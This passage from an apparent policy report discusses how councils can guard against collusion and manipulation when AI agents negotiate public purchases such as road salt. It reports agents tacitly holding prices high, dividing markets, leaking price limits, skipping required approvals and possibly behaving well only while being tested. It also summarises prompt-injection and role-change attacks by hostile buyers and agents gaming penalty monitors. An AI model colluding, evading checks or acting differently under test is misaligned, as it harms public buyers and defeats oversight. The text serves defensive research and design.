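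If the agents only read award notices and respond to them, the suppliers have probably broken no law, even if the agents hold the price at 90 for a long time, as the simulations suggest they could. Even an instruction never to undercut rivals is a unilateral decision if no competitor knows of it or has agreed to do the same, although investigators would want to know why it was given. The suppliers would lose this defence if their agents used bids to communicate, for example by encoding a proposed market division in the last digits of a price.

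### Certificates and exclusion

A certificate of independent pricing is a signed statement that a supplier decided its bid without consulting competitors. The long-standing US federal version covers the prices, the decision to bid, and "the methods or factors used to calculate the prices". The supplier must also confirm that it has not knowingly disclosed its prices to competitors before the bids are opened. The reference to methods could matter for suppliers that use a shared pricing service, although the certificate covers only communications intended to restrict competition.

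Certificates can make it easier to punish collusion, because a false one may be an offence or a breach of contract in its own right. They also make someone at the firm responsible for finding out what its agent has done. A US supplier that signs without checking risks liability under the False Claims Act, which covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lies. The government can recover three times its loss under the Act. The European Commission says the proposed EU regulation would require electronic integrity declarations for high-risk procedures.

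A supplier whose agent only reacts to published prices could honestly sign such a certificate, because the certificate covers contact with competitors and there was none. A council that wants to know about the agent's instructions or data sources has to ask separately.

Exclusion from future tenders can hurt a firm that depends on public customers more than a fine does. Under the 2014 EU directive, a buyer may exclude a bidder if it has "sufficiently plausible indications" of an agreement to distort competition, without waiting for a court or competition authority to rule. Without a conviction, the exclusion can last up to three years. A firm can avoid exclusion by showing that it has compensated the victims, cooperated with the investigation and taken steps to prevent a repeat. For a supplier whose agent misbehaved, those steps might include replacing the software and keeping logs of its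 messages.

UK law requires the council to exclude a firm in some cartel cases and permits it to in others, but the council must consider the firm's evidence that the conduct is unlikely to recur. US agencies can bar a firm for antitrust violations connected with its bids, generally for up to three years. These rules all depend on an infringement or an agreement, so they are no more useful against tacit collusion than competition law is. A council that excluded a supplier only because its agent never undercut anyone would probably lose if the supplier challenged the decision.

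Exclusion can also make a concentrated market worse. If the council excludes two of its four salt suppliers, the remaining two need a discount factor of only 0.5, instead of 0.75, to sustain a high price. The council might therefore do better to require suppliers to replace their agents than to exclude the suppliers.

### Should the law cover tacit collusion?

American scholars have disagreed since the 1960s about whether antitrust law should punish tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Donald Turner, later the government's chief antitrust official, argued in 1962 that firms in a concentrated market act rationally when they take account of each other's prices, and that a court could hardly order them to stop. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that tacit collusion is a choice, and that firms would avoid it if the penalties were high enough. More recently,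 Louis Kaplow has argued that it makes little economic sense for the law to depend on how firms communicated, since the harm comes from the high price.

AI agents strengthen the case for reform. The agreement requirement works partly because human competitors usually have to talk to fix prices, which leaves evidence. If agents can reach the same prices without talking, the rule will cover less of the harm. Agents also weaken Turner's objection about remedies, because a regulator can't order a sales manager to forget what rivals charged last month, but it can order a firm to remove that data from its agent's inputs. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed prohibiting certain kinds of pricing algorithm, which investigators could identify by testing the software. Under his proposal, a high price would not itself be an offence.

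The main objection to reform is the risk of mistaking innocent pricing for collusion. High prices can come from high costs, a cold winter or a supplier that owns the only depot within reach. It is hard to distinguish collusion from bad learning with the proposed audits, which would need far more data than exists for a monthly tender. The threat of fines might also lead firms to avoid pricing software altogether, including software that would help them undercut rivals faster. A small salt supplier would also find it difficult to prove that the agent it bought had bid 90 for legitimate reasons.

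Jain and Kiran, who are software engineers, make a narrower proposal, in which firms would disclose the prompts they give to pricing agents and test different wordings before use, and regulators would define safe harbours for independent decisions. In their experiment, two Gemini agents chose how much of two products to make. With a prompt about efficiency, each agent took over one product after two rounds, while a prompt about beating the competitor led to partial specialisation after five. The experiment was small, with ten rounds for each prompt, and firms can also specialise for reasons that benefit customers. Still, it illustrates why a rule about prompts would be hard to write, since the agents divided the market faster with the prompt that looked more harmless.

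UK law already lets the competition authority act against tacit collusion even if no firm has broken the law. Through a market investigation, it can order changes to a market that isn't working well. In one such investigation in 2014, the authority concluded that the large cement producers in Great Britain were coordinating, without finding that they had formed a cartel. It required one of them to sell a cement plant, delayed the publication of production and sales data, and restricted the letters producers used to announce price rises to customers.

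This approach seems better suited to bidding agents than fines are. The authority must show that competition is weak but not why each agent bid as it did, and an honest supplier faces no punishment for past bids. But the council would not recover what it had overpaid, and the investigation would have to cover a market large enough to justify the cost. It would also be slow. The cement investigation took two years, and a council buying salt every month would have held 24 tenders in that time.

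## What safeguards should a public buyer adopt?

A public buyer should have ordinary software decide which prices its agent may offer and accept, hide the price limit from the agent that talks to suppliers, and require an official's signature on larger deals. Price controls outside the language model worked well in simulations, whereas supplier declarations and certificates for agents are still proposals. In most simulations of collusion, penalties reduced it more than instructions did, but a council has little power to fine suppliers for high prices, so its best protection is usually another independent supplier.

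### Price limits outside the model

A language model can break a price limit that exists only in its instructions, so a public buyer should also use a separate program to block any price outside the limit. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such a program in *Organizational Control Layer*, using a selling agent with a minimum price of 90. Fifty simulated buyers made very low offers, tried to get private data, wasted time or tried to change the agent's role. Without the program, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in 88% of negotiations and closed 6 of 50 deals without a violation. With the program, the agent closed 48 of 50 deals and no violation got through.

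Much of this success came from what the program did after blocking an offer. In a separate test with another model, blocking alone led to valid deals in 60% of negotiations, and replacing the blocked offer with a permitted one raised this to 94%. But the program replaced any price below 90 with 90. If a council with a limit of 100 copied this rule, its program would replace a forbidden offer of 105 with 100, the highest price the council can accept. The program should instead repeat the agent's last permitted offer or call an official.

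The check is cheap, but it covers only the rules its designer wrote down. When Shi and colleagues gave a seller deliberately weak instructions, hostile buyers got it to break a rule in 57% of negotiations despite the fixed limits. Adding three privacy rules cut this to 31%. Using all 26 rules the system had drafted cut it to 29%, but also wrongly blocked something in 13% of harmless negotiations. Liu found that neither better instructions nor a check in code helped much on the one model tested, probably because blocking bad deals doesn't help an agent find good ones.

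A formula that sets every offer gives more control than a limit, and Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, tested one for a freight broker. The language model only puts the formula's prices into words. In its basic form, the formula is

offer in round t = opening + (t / T)^(1/β) × (target − opening)

Here T is the number of rounds, and a lower β means the program holds firm for longer. Suppose the council opens at 64 a tonne with a target of 84, ten rounds and β set to 0.5. It offers 69 in round five, 76.80 in round eight and 84 in round ten. The program accepts the supplier's price once it is no higher than the council's next offer.

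In completed deals, the formula saved 69% of the gap between the broker's lowest and highest permitted prices, compared with 64% for a language model that chose its own prices. The language model closed 69.6% of deals and the formula 64.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. If a failed negotiation saves nothing, the two methods did equally well overall. The formula's advantage is that an auditor can recompute every offer.

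The formula's weakness is its rigidity. Against suppliers that made almost no concessions, it closed 4% of deals, while the language model closed 33%. A supplier that faced the same schedule every month could also learn to wait for round ten, so the council should vary the target and the number of rounds between purchases. Two of the three researchers work for a freight company, and the team tested the formula only on synthetic loads.

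### Keeping the limit from the agent that talks

A public buyer can keep its agent from revealing its spending limit by not giving the agent that number. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that mentioned "our budget of $4,200" when asking a moving company for a quote, although the dispatcher hadn't asked about it. In another run with the same prompt, the agent left out the budget and gave the addresses, the floor and the inventory, which were more useful for a quote.

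When a formula sets the prices, withholding the limit from the agent has almost no drawback, because the agent needs only the current offer of 69 to write its message. The program should also withhold any price at which the agent may accept without asking. Liu found that some models stated this number in up to 20% of negotiations. Suppliers can still infer something from the pattern of offers.

The damage from a leak depends partly on the supplier's model. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten models bargain with copies of themselves over a single item. They scored an even split as 1 and a failed negotiation as 0. In one condition the agents knew only whether a deal was possible, and in the other they knew both sides' limits. Knowing the limits raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

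In simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers, exact knowledge of everyone's values and costs led some models to demand so much that trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95% of the possible gains when they knew only how the traders ranked, and 64% when they knew the exact figures. Both sides received the information, so these experiments don't measure the effect of a one-sided leak. The models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested gained nothing from such a leak, but the council can't rely on that result because it doesn't choose the supplier's model.

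### Treating supplier text as data

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) separates the trusted prompt, which the system's designer writes, from untrusted outside data to guard against hidden instructions. A council can build this separation into its forms. Suppliers enter price, tonnage and delivery date in fixed fields that a program reads. A language model only summarises the free text and cannot score, accept or send anything. In the freight system, the pricing formula never receives the supplier's messages, so a hidden instruction can't change an offer.

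Filters that look for suspicious text can add some protection. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tests several on legal contracts with fourteen kinds of planted text. Nine are meant to direct the review, which such filters look for. Another three make false assertions or claim authority, which is a serious problem in contracts but outside the filters' purpose. A false claim about delivery times would also get past them, so someone still has to check the facts.

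Strict defences can also hurt honest bidders, as the test on municipal aid applications showed. Bicakci proposes converting each grant application to a standard form before the model reads it, and factoring any detected attacks into the evaluation. A council should have an official check each detection before it affects the evaluation, because an honest firm could lose the contract over a false alarm.

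### Trials before use

A central purchasing body is better placed than a single council to test candidate agents against several vendors' models. It should also test the candidates as sellers, since suppliers may use the same products and some models bargain very differently when selling than when buying.

Fair comparisons need opponents that behave the same way every time. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a fixed policy sets the opponent's prices and decides whether it accepts an offer, while a language model only writes its messages. Liu runs every situation with seven tactics, so that a change in the result can be traced to the tactic. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* adds a strict test for leaks, in which the agent must not even admit that it has a minimum price.

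A public buyer needs many trials to test whether an agent keeps its limit secret. If the agent leaks nothing in 20 trials, its true leak rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, compared with 1% after 300 clean trials. The buyer should also check whether the agent fulfills its duties to the user, not just how many deals it makes, because 48% of the agreements in Liu's experiment breached at least one such duty.

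The computing costs of a trial are modest, and one of the pricing studies below cost roughly $100 in model fees. Expertise is harder to find. Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* describes many agencies that buy AI tools but can't check vendors' claims. Chile's national digital agency built a test environment to check such claims, according to Procurement Magazine's *An 'Expensive Failure'*. Even good trials can't include every tactic a supplier might invent.

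### Approval and records

An official can catch problems that no rule anticipated, such as a very cheap offer from a firm with no lorries. A council could copy the two price thresholds in Liu's simulations. Its agent might accept prices up to 75 a tonne without approval, ask an official about prices between 75 and 85, and refuse anything higher. The program must enforce these limits, because models that had such rules only in their instructions skipped a required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations.

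A separate approval threshold for order value should apply to the combined value of recent orders from the same supplier. Otherwise a supplier's agent could suggest splitting 200 tonnes into four orders, each too small to need approval. Shi and colleagues' system can refer decisions to a person, but they didn't test this feature. A second language model is a poor substitute for a person if it is a copy of the first, because *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) finds that the two share blind spots.

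Logs should contain every message, every blocked offer, the model's version and instructions, and the name of the official who approved the result, so that an auditor can reconstruct the deal and the council can answer a losing bidder's challenge. Governments can already review purchasing records on a large scale. According to the OECD, a Brazilian tool called Alice checked nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits. It has also cut the average audit time from 400 days to eight. Alice checks for fraud and errors, so its results are only indirect evidence of how well governments could oversee AI agents.

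Logs can include the agent's written reasoning, but auditors shouldn't rely on it. When Lee and Park compared nine models, the model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected how it set prices still priced above the competitive level.

### What to ask of suppliers

The council can't see how suppliers' agents work, so it has to ask the suppliers. In a short declaration, each would state who operates its bidding agent, which model or pricing service the agent uses, whether that service works for other bidders, and what non-public data it draws on. If three of five salt suppliers name the same pricing service, the council learns that it may have fewer independent bids than it thought.

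Suppliers should also keep records of their agents' instructions, messages and bids, and accept responsibility for what their agents do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues for making controls of this kind compulsory, because collusion is profitable for the firms that would have to adopt them. This proposal is untested. Buying for Victoria's *Navigating AI procurement*, guidance from the Australian state's government, suggests a further condition restricting the use of tender information in public AI tools.

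Such duties are hardest on small firms. A haulier with two lorries may not know which model its quoting software contains. It should be allowed to name the product and let the software company file one declaration for all its customers. A firm that bids by hand would only need to say so. If the paperwork drove away one of three independent bidders, the expected price in the earlier example would rise from 70 to 73.30 a tonne, which adds almost 670 for 200 tonnes. Australia has put model contract clauses for AI into its government marketplace, and a central purchasing body could distribute standard conditions for bidding agents the same way.

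An agent's instructions may contain a firm's costs and margins, but the council doesn't need to read them during the tender. The supplier can keep the file and submit a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator who later obtained the file could use the code to check that it was the original. The declarations should stay confidential too, since suppliers could use a public list to see which rivals use the same software. These safeguards don't stop a supplier from lying, or its agent from keeping prices high by reacting to award notices.

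### Instructions, penalties and new competitors

A council could require suppliers to tell their agents not to collude. Three studies compared instructions or warnings of this kind with penalties.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues had studied, with seven runs of 300 rounds per condition. An index measured prices from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). The index was 0.569 with the instructions that favoured high prices, and a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored lowered it to 0.242.

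A penalty lowered it further, to 0.080. The simulated regulator multiplied each seller's total overcharges by a probability of detection that rose with prices, then subtracted the result from the profit shown to the agent. The agents never received the formula, and the penalty averaged less than 5% of profit in the final rounds.

Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level lowered the index the most, to −0.367, measured against the lower competitive price for a market with that seller. Part of the drop comes from ordinary competition, and Garra notes that prices below the competitive level aren't necessarily a good target. The results come from one model and few runs.

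In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested published rules with automatic enforcement. Two firms chose how much of two products to make, and they could collude by dividing the products between themselves. The researchers used six combinations of models and ran each of three regimes 90 times. The first regime had no rules, the second put a written ban on collusion in the prompts, and the third added monitoring and penalties. In the third, a program monitored production figures and issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that stopped dividing the market could earn relief.

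On a scale from 0 to 4, collusion averaged 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with enforcement. With GPT-5 Mini on both sides, the ban made collusion worse. The enforcement program had to intervene constantly, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 24% of runs still ended in strong or severe collusion. It based penalties on some of the same measures that the researchers used to score collusion, so agents could have lowered their scores partly by avoiding the pattern it looked for.

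The third study, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), used a small DeepSeek model in a market like Garra's. Telling agents to avoid collusion raised the average price, because the agents priced so badly that both customers and sellers were worse off. Fines set by another copy of the model made little difference. The same kinds of instruction worked better with GPT-5.4.

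| Study and measure | No safeguard | Warning or ban in the prompt | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garra, price index | 0.569 | 0.242 | 0.080 |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, price (competitive level 1.47) | 1.67 | 1.90 | 1.64 |

An instruction is therefore worth requiring, since it costs almost nothing, but the council can't know whether it will work on a particular supplier's model. Penalties need to outweigh the gain from collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express this as

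p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

where p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty and S is what the penalty costs the firm. If two salt suppliers each earn 3,000 a month more by holding the price at 90, and p is 20%, the penalty must cost at least 15,000.

The simulated regulators also knew the competitive outcome and could punish firms without proving an agreement, advantages that a council lacks. A council can instead announce how it will respond to high bids, for example by rejecting them all and opening the order to other suppliers. Suppliers would then risk losing sales without any finding of guilt, but none of the three studies tested this approach.

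### Certificates, leniency and whistleblowing

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that agents pass a test of their behaviour before making market decisions. One of its experiments supports testing prices rather than reading the agent's reasoning. The researchers altered the small DeepSeek model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive. The paper's profit-based price index moved between 0.013 and 0.781, but a model reading the agents' reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. A panel of seven judging models did no better.

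Under the proposal, the tests would stay off the public internet and change often. Examiners would measure the actual prices and profits an agent achieved against many kinds of opponent, and the agent would have to price sensibly as well as competitively. A certificate would apply to one fixed set of instructions and lapse if anyone changed them or retrained the model. A narrow certificate, such as one for salt in one region, would be more reliable than one covering all of a model's uses, but each supplier might need several.

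One objection to testing agents in simulated markets is that these markets leave out the uncertainty and varied costs of real ones. But real markets also have features that help collusion, according to the proposal, such as stable competitors and seasonal demand. Another objection is that people may lawfully react to rivals' prices, so software should have the same freedom. The reply is that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult, and agents may not. A more practical problem is that an agent might recognise the test and compete only while it lasts. A council can't run a certification scheme alone, and requiring certificates before one exists would only reduce the number of bidders.

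*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adapts the tools used against human cartels to AI agents. Sanctions could include lower training scores, the loss of a communication channel, or temporary or permanent exclusion from the market. Under a leniency rule, the first agent to report collusion and hand over its logs would avoid these sanctions. A separate whistleblower agent could earn a reward for each report that an overseer confirmed.

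Leniency works on people because each conspirator fears another will confess first. In the European truck cartel, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel, while the other manufacturers paid €2.93 billion. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal that applies similar logic to pricing agents. The first agent to cut its price would receive a guaranteed income if the others punished it with still lower prices. If the guarantee removed the fear of a price war, the agents would compete and it would not have to be paid. For a council, though, guaranteeing one supplier's income could conflict with its duty to treat bidders alike.

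These ideas have other weaknesses. An agent that has learned to keep prices high may not see anything it recognises as a conspiracy to report. Agents could file false reports about rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. A developer can also replace a punished agent with a slightly altered copy. Public buyers can reduce this last problem by sanctioning the supplier rather than the agent, because a company's identity is much harder to change than its software. The most usable version today is probably an existing leniency programme for firms, with agents' logs as evidence.

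### When safeguards conflict

Human approval loses its value when officials must approve more deals than they can read. A central body with 810,000 orders a year would need about 40 full-time officials to spend five minutes on each. Reviewing only the largest 5% would take two officials. The body could also check a random sample of the rest, and occasionally plant a bad deal to see whether anyone notices.

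If every council used the same buying agent, one team could test it thoroughly and auditors would need to learn only one system. But a supplier that found a weakness could exploit it everywhere, and a faulty update would reach every council on the same day. Certification could also steer suppliers toward a few approved models with identical instructions. A better compromise is to standardise logs, price checks and tests but leave the choice of model open. This would keep some variety, although using different models doesn't reliably make the agents compete harder.

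*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends automatically suspending agents when their prices move together, but this could also remove competitors a council needs. The council can let a firm bid by hand while its agent is suspended. Complete logs also carry a risk, because they contain the council's limits and tactics. The council should store those details separately and release them only to auditors while the same suppliers are still bidding.

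### The salt purchase from start to finish

In May, the council starts designing a framework agreement for next winter. It invites suppliers from outside the region and lets small firms bid for a single depot. Officials describe the salt and delivery in measurable terms, and plan to fill the depot over the summer so they can reject a bad offer. Using past contracts and fuel costs, they set the agent a target of 75 a tonne and a limit of 85, and store both in the pricing program.

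The central purchasing body tests the buying agent against several models, with at least 300 attempts to make it reveal its negotiating limit and a set of bids containing hidden instructions. Officials then handle three orders themselves while the agent recommends offers that nobody sends.

In the July tender notice, the council explains how suppliers will compete for each order, when it may negotiate, and when an agent's acceptance becomes binding. The notice includes the supplier declaration and the duty to keep records. The council also forbids bidders' agents to communicate with each other about the tender, and warns that it may reject every bid and look elsewhere if prices are too high. After choosing the framework suppliers, it sends the required summaries and waits before signing.

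When the council needs 200 tonnes in October, each supplier submits one sealed bid in fixed fields. After the deadline, a program opens all the bids together, compares them with the council's limit and checks that each delivery promise matches the supplier's other documents. If the bids are 83, 79, 76 and 74, the council accepts 74. It doesn't ask for improved offers, because a second round would let a cartel's chosen winner respond if another member had undercut it.

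The agent bargains only if a single valid bid arrives. It then uses the formula, receives only the current offer, and passes anything unusual to an official. If several bids arrive but all exceed 85, officials reject them and seek another supplier, unless the depot is nearly empty and the council has to pay more.

Any order above 10,000 needs an official's signature. At 74 a tonne, the order costs 14,800, so an official compares the price with the next bid, last month's price and the cost of diesel before signing. The software may place a 50-tonne top-up for 3,700 on its own, until such orders total 20,000 in a quarter.

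After the award, a program checks deliveries and invoices against the bid. An official decides every request for a higher price and sees the total of all earlier increases, so that a supplier can't bid low and then make up the difference through small increases. Each quarter, officials read a sample of the automatic orders and test the bids for signs of collusion. If they find any, they send the full record, including losing bids, to the competition authority and invite a new supplier to the next tender that allows one. The purchasing body repeats its trials whenever the vendor changes the model. If the agent reveals its limit or places an order it shouldn't have, officials switch it off and buy the salt themselves until they find the cause.
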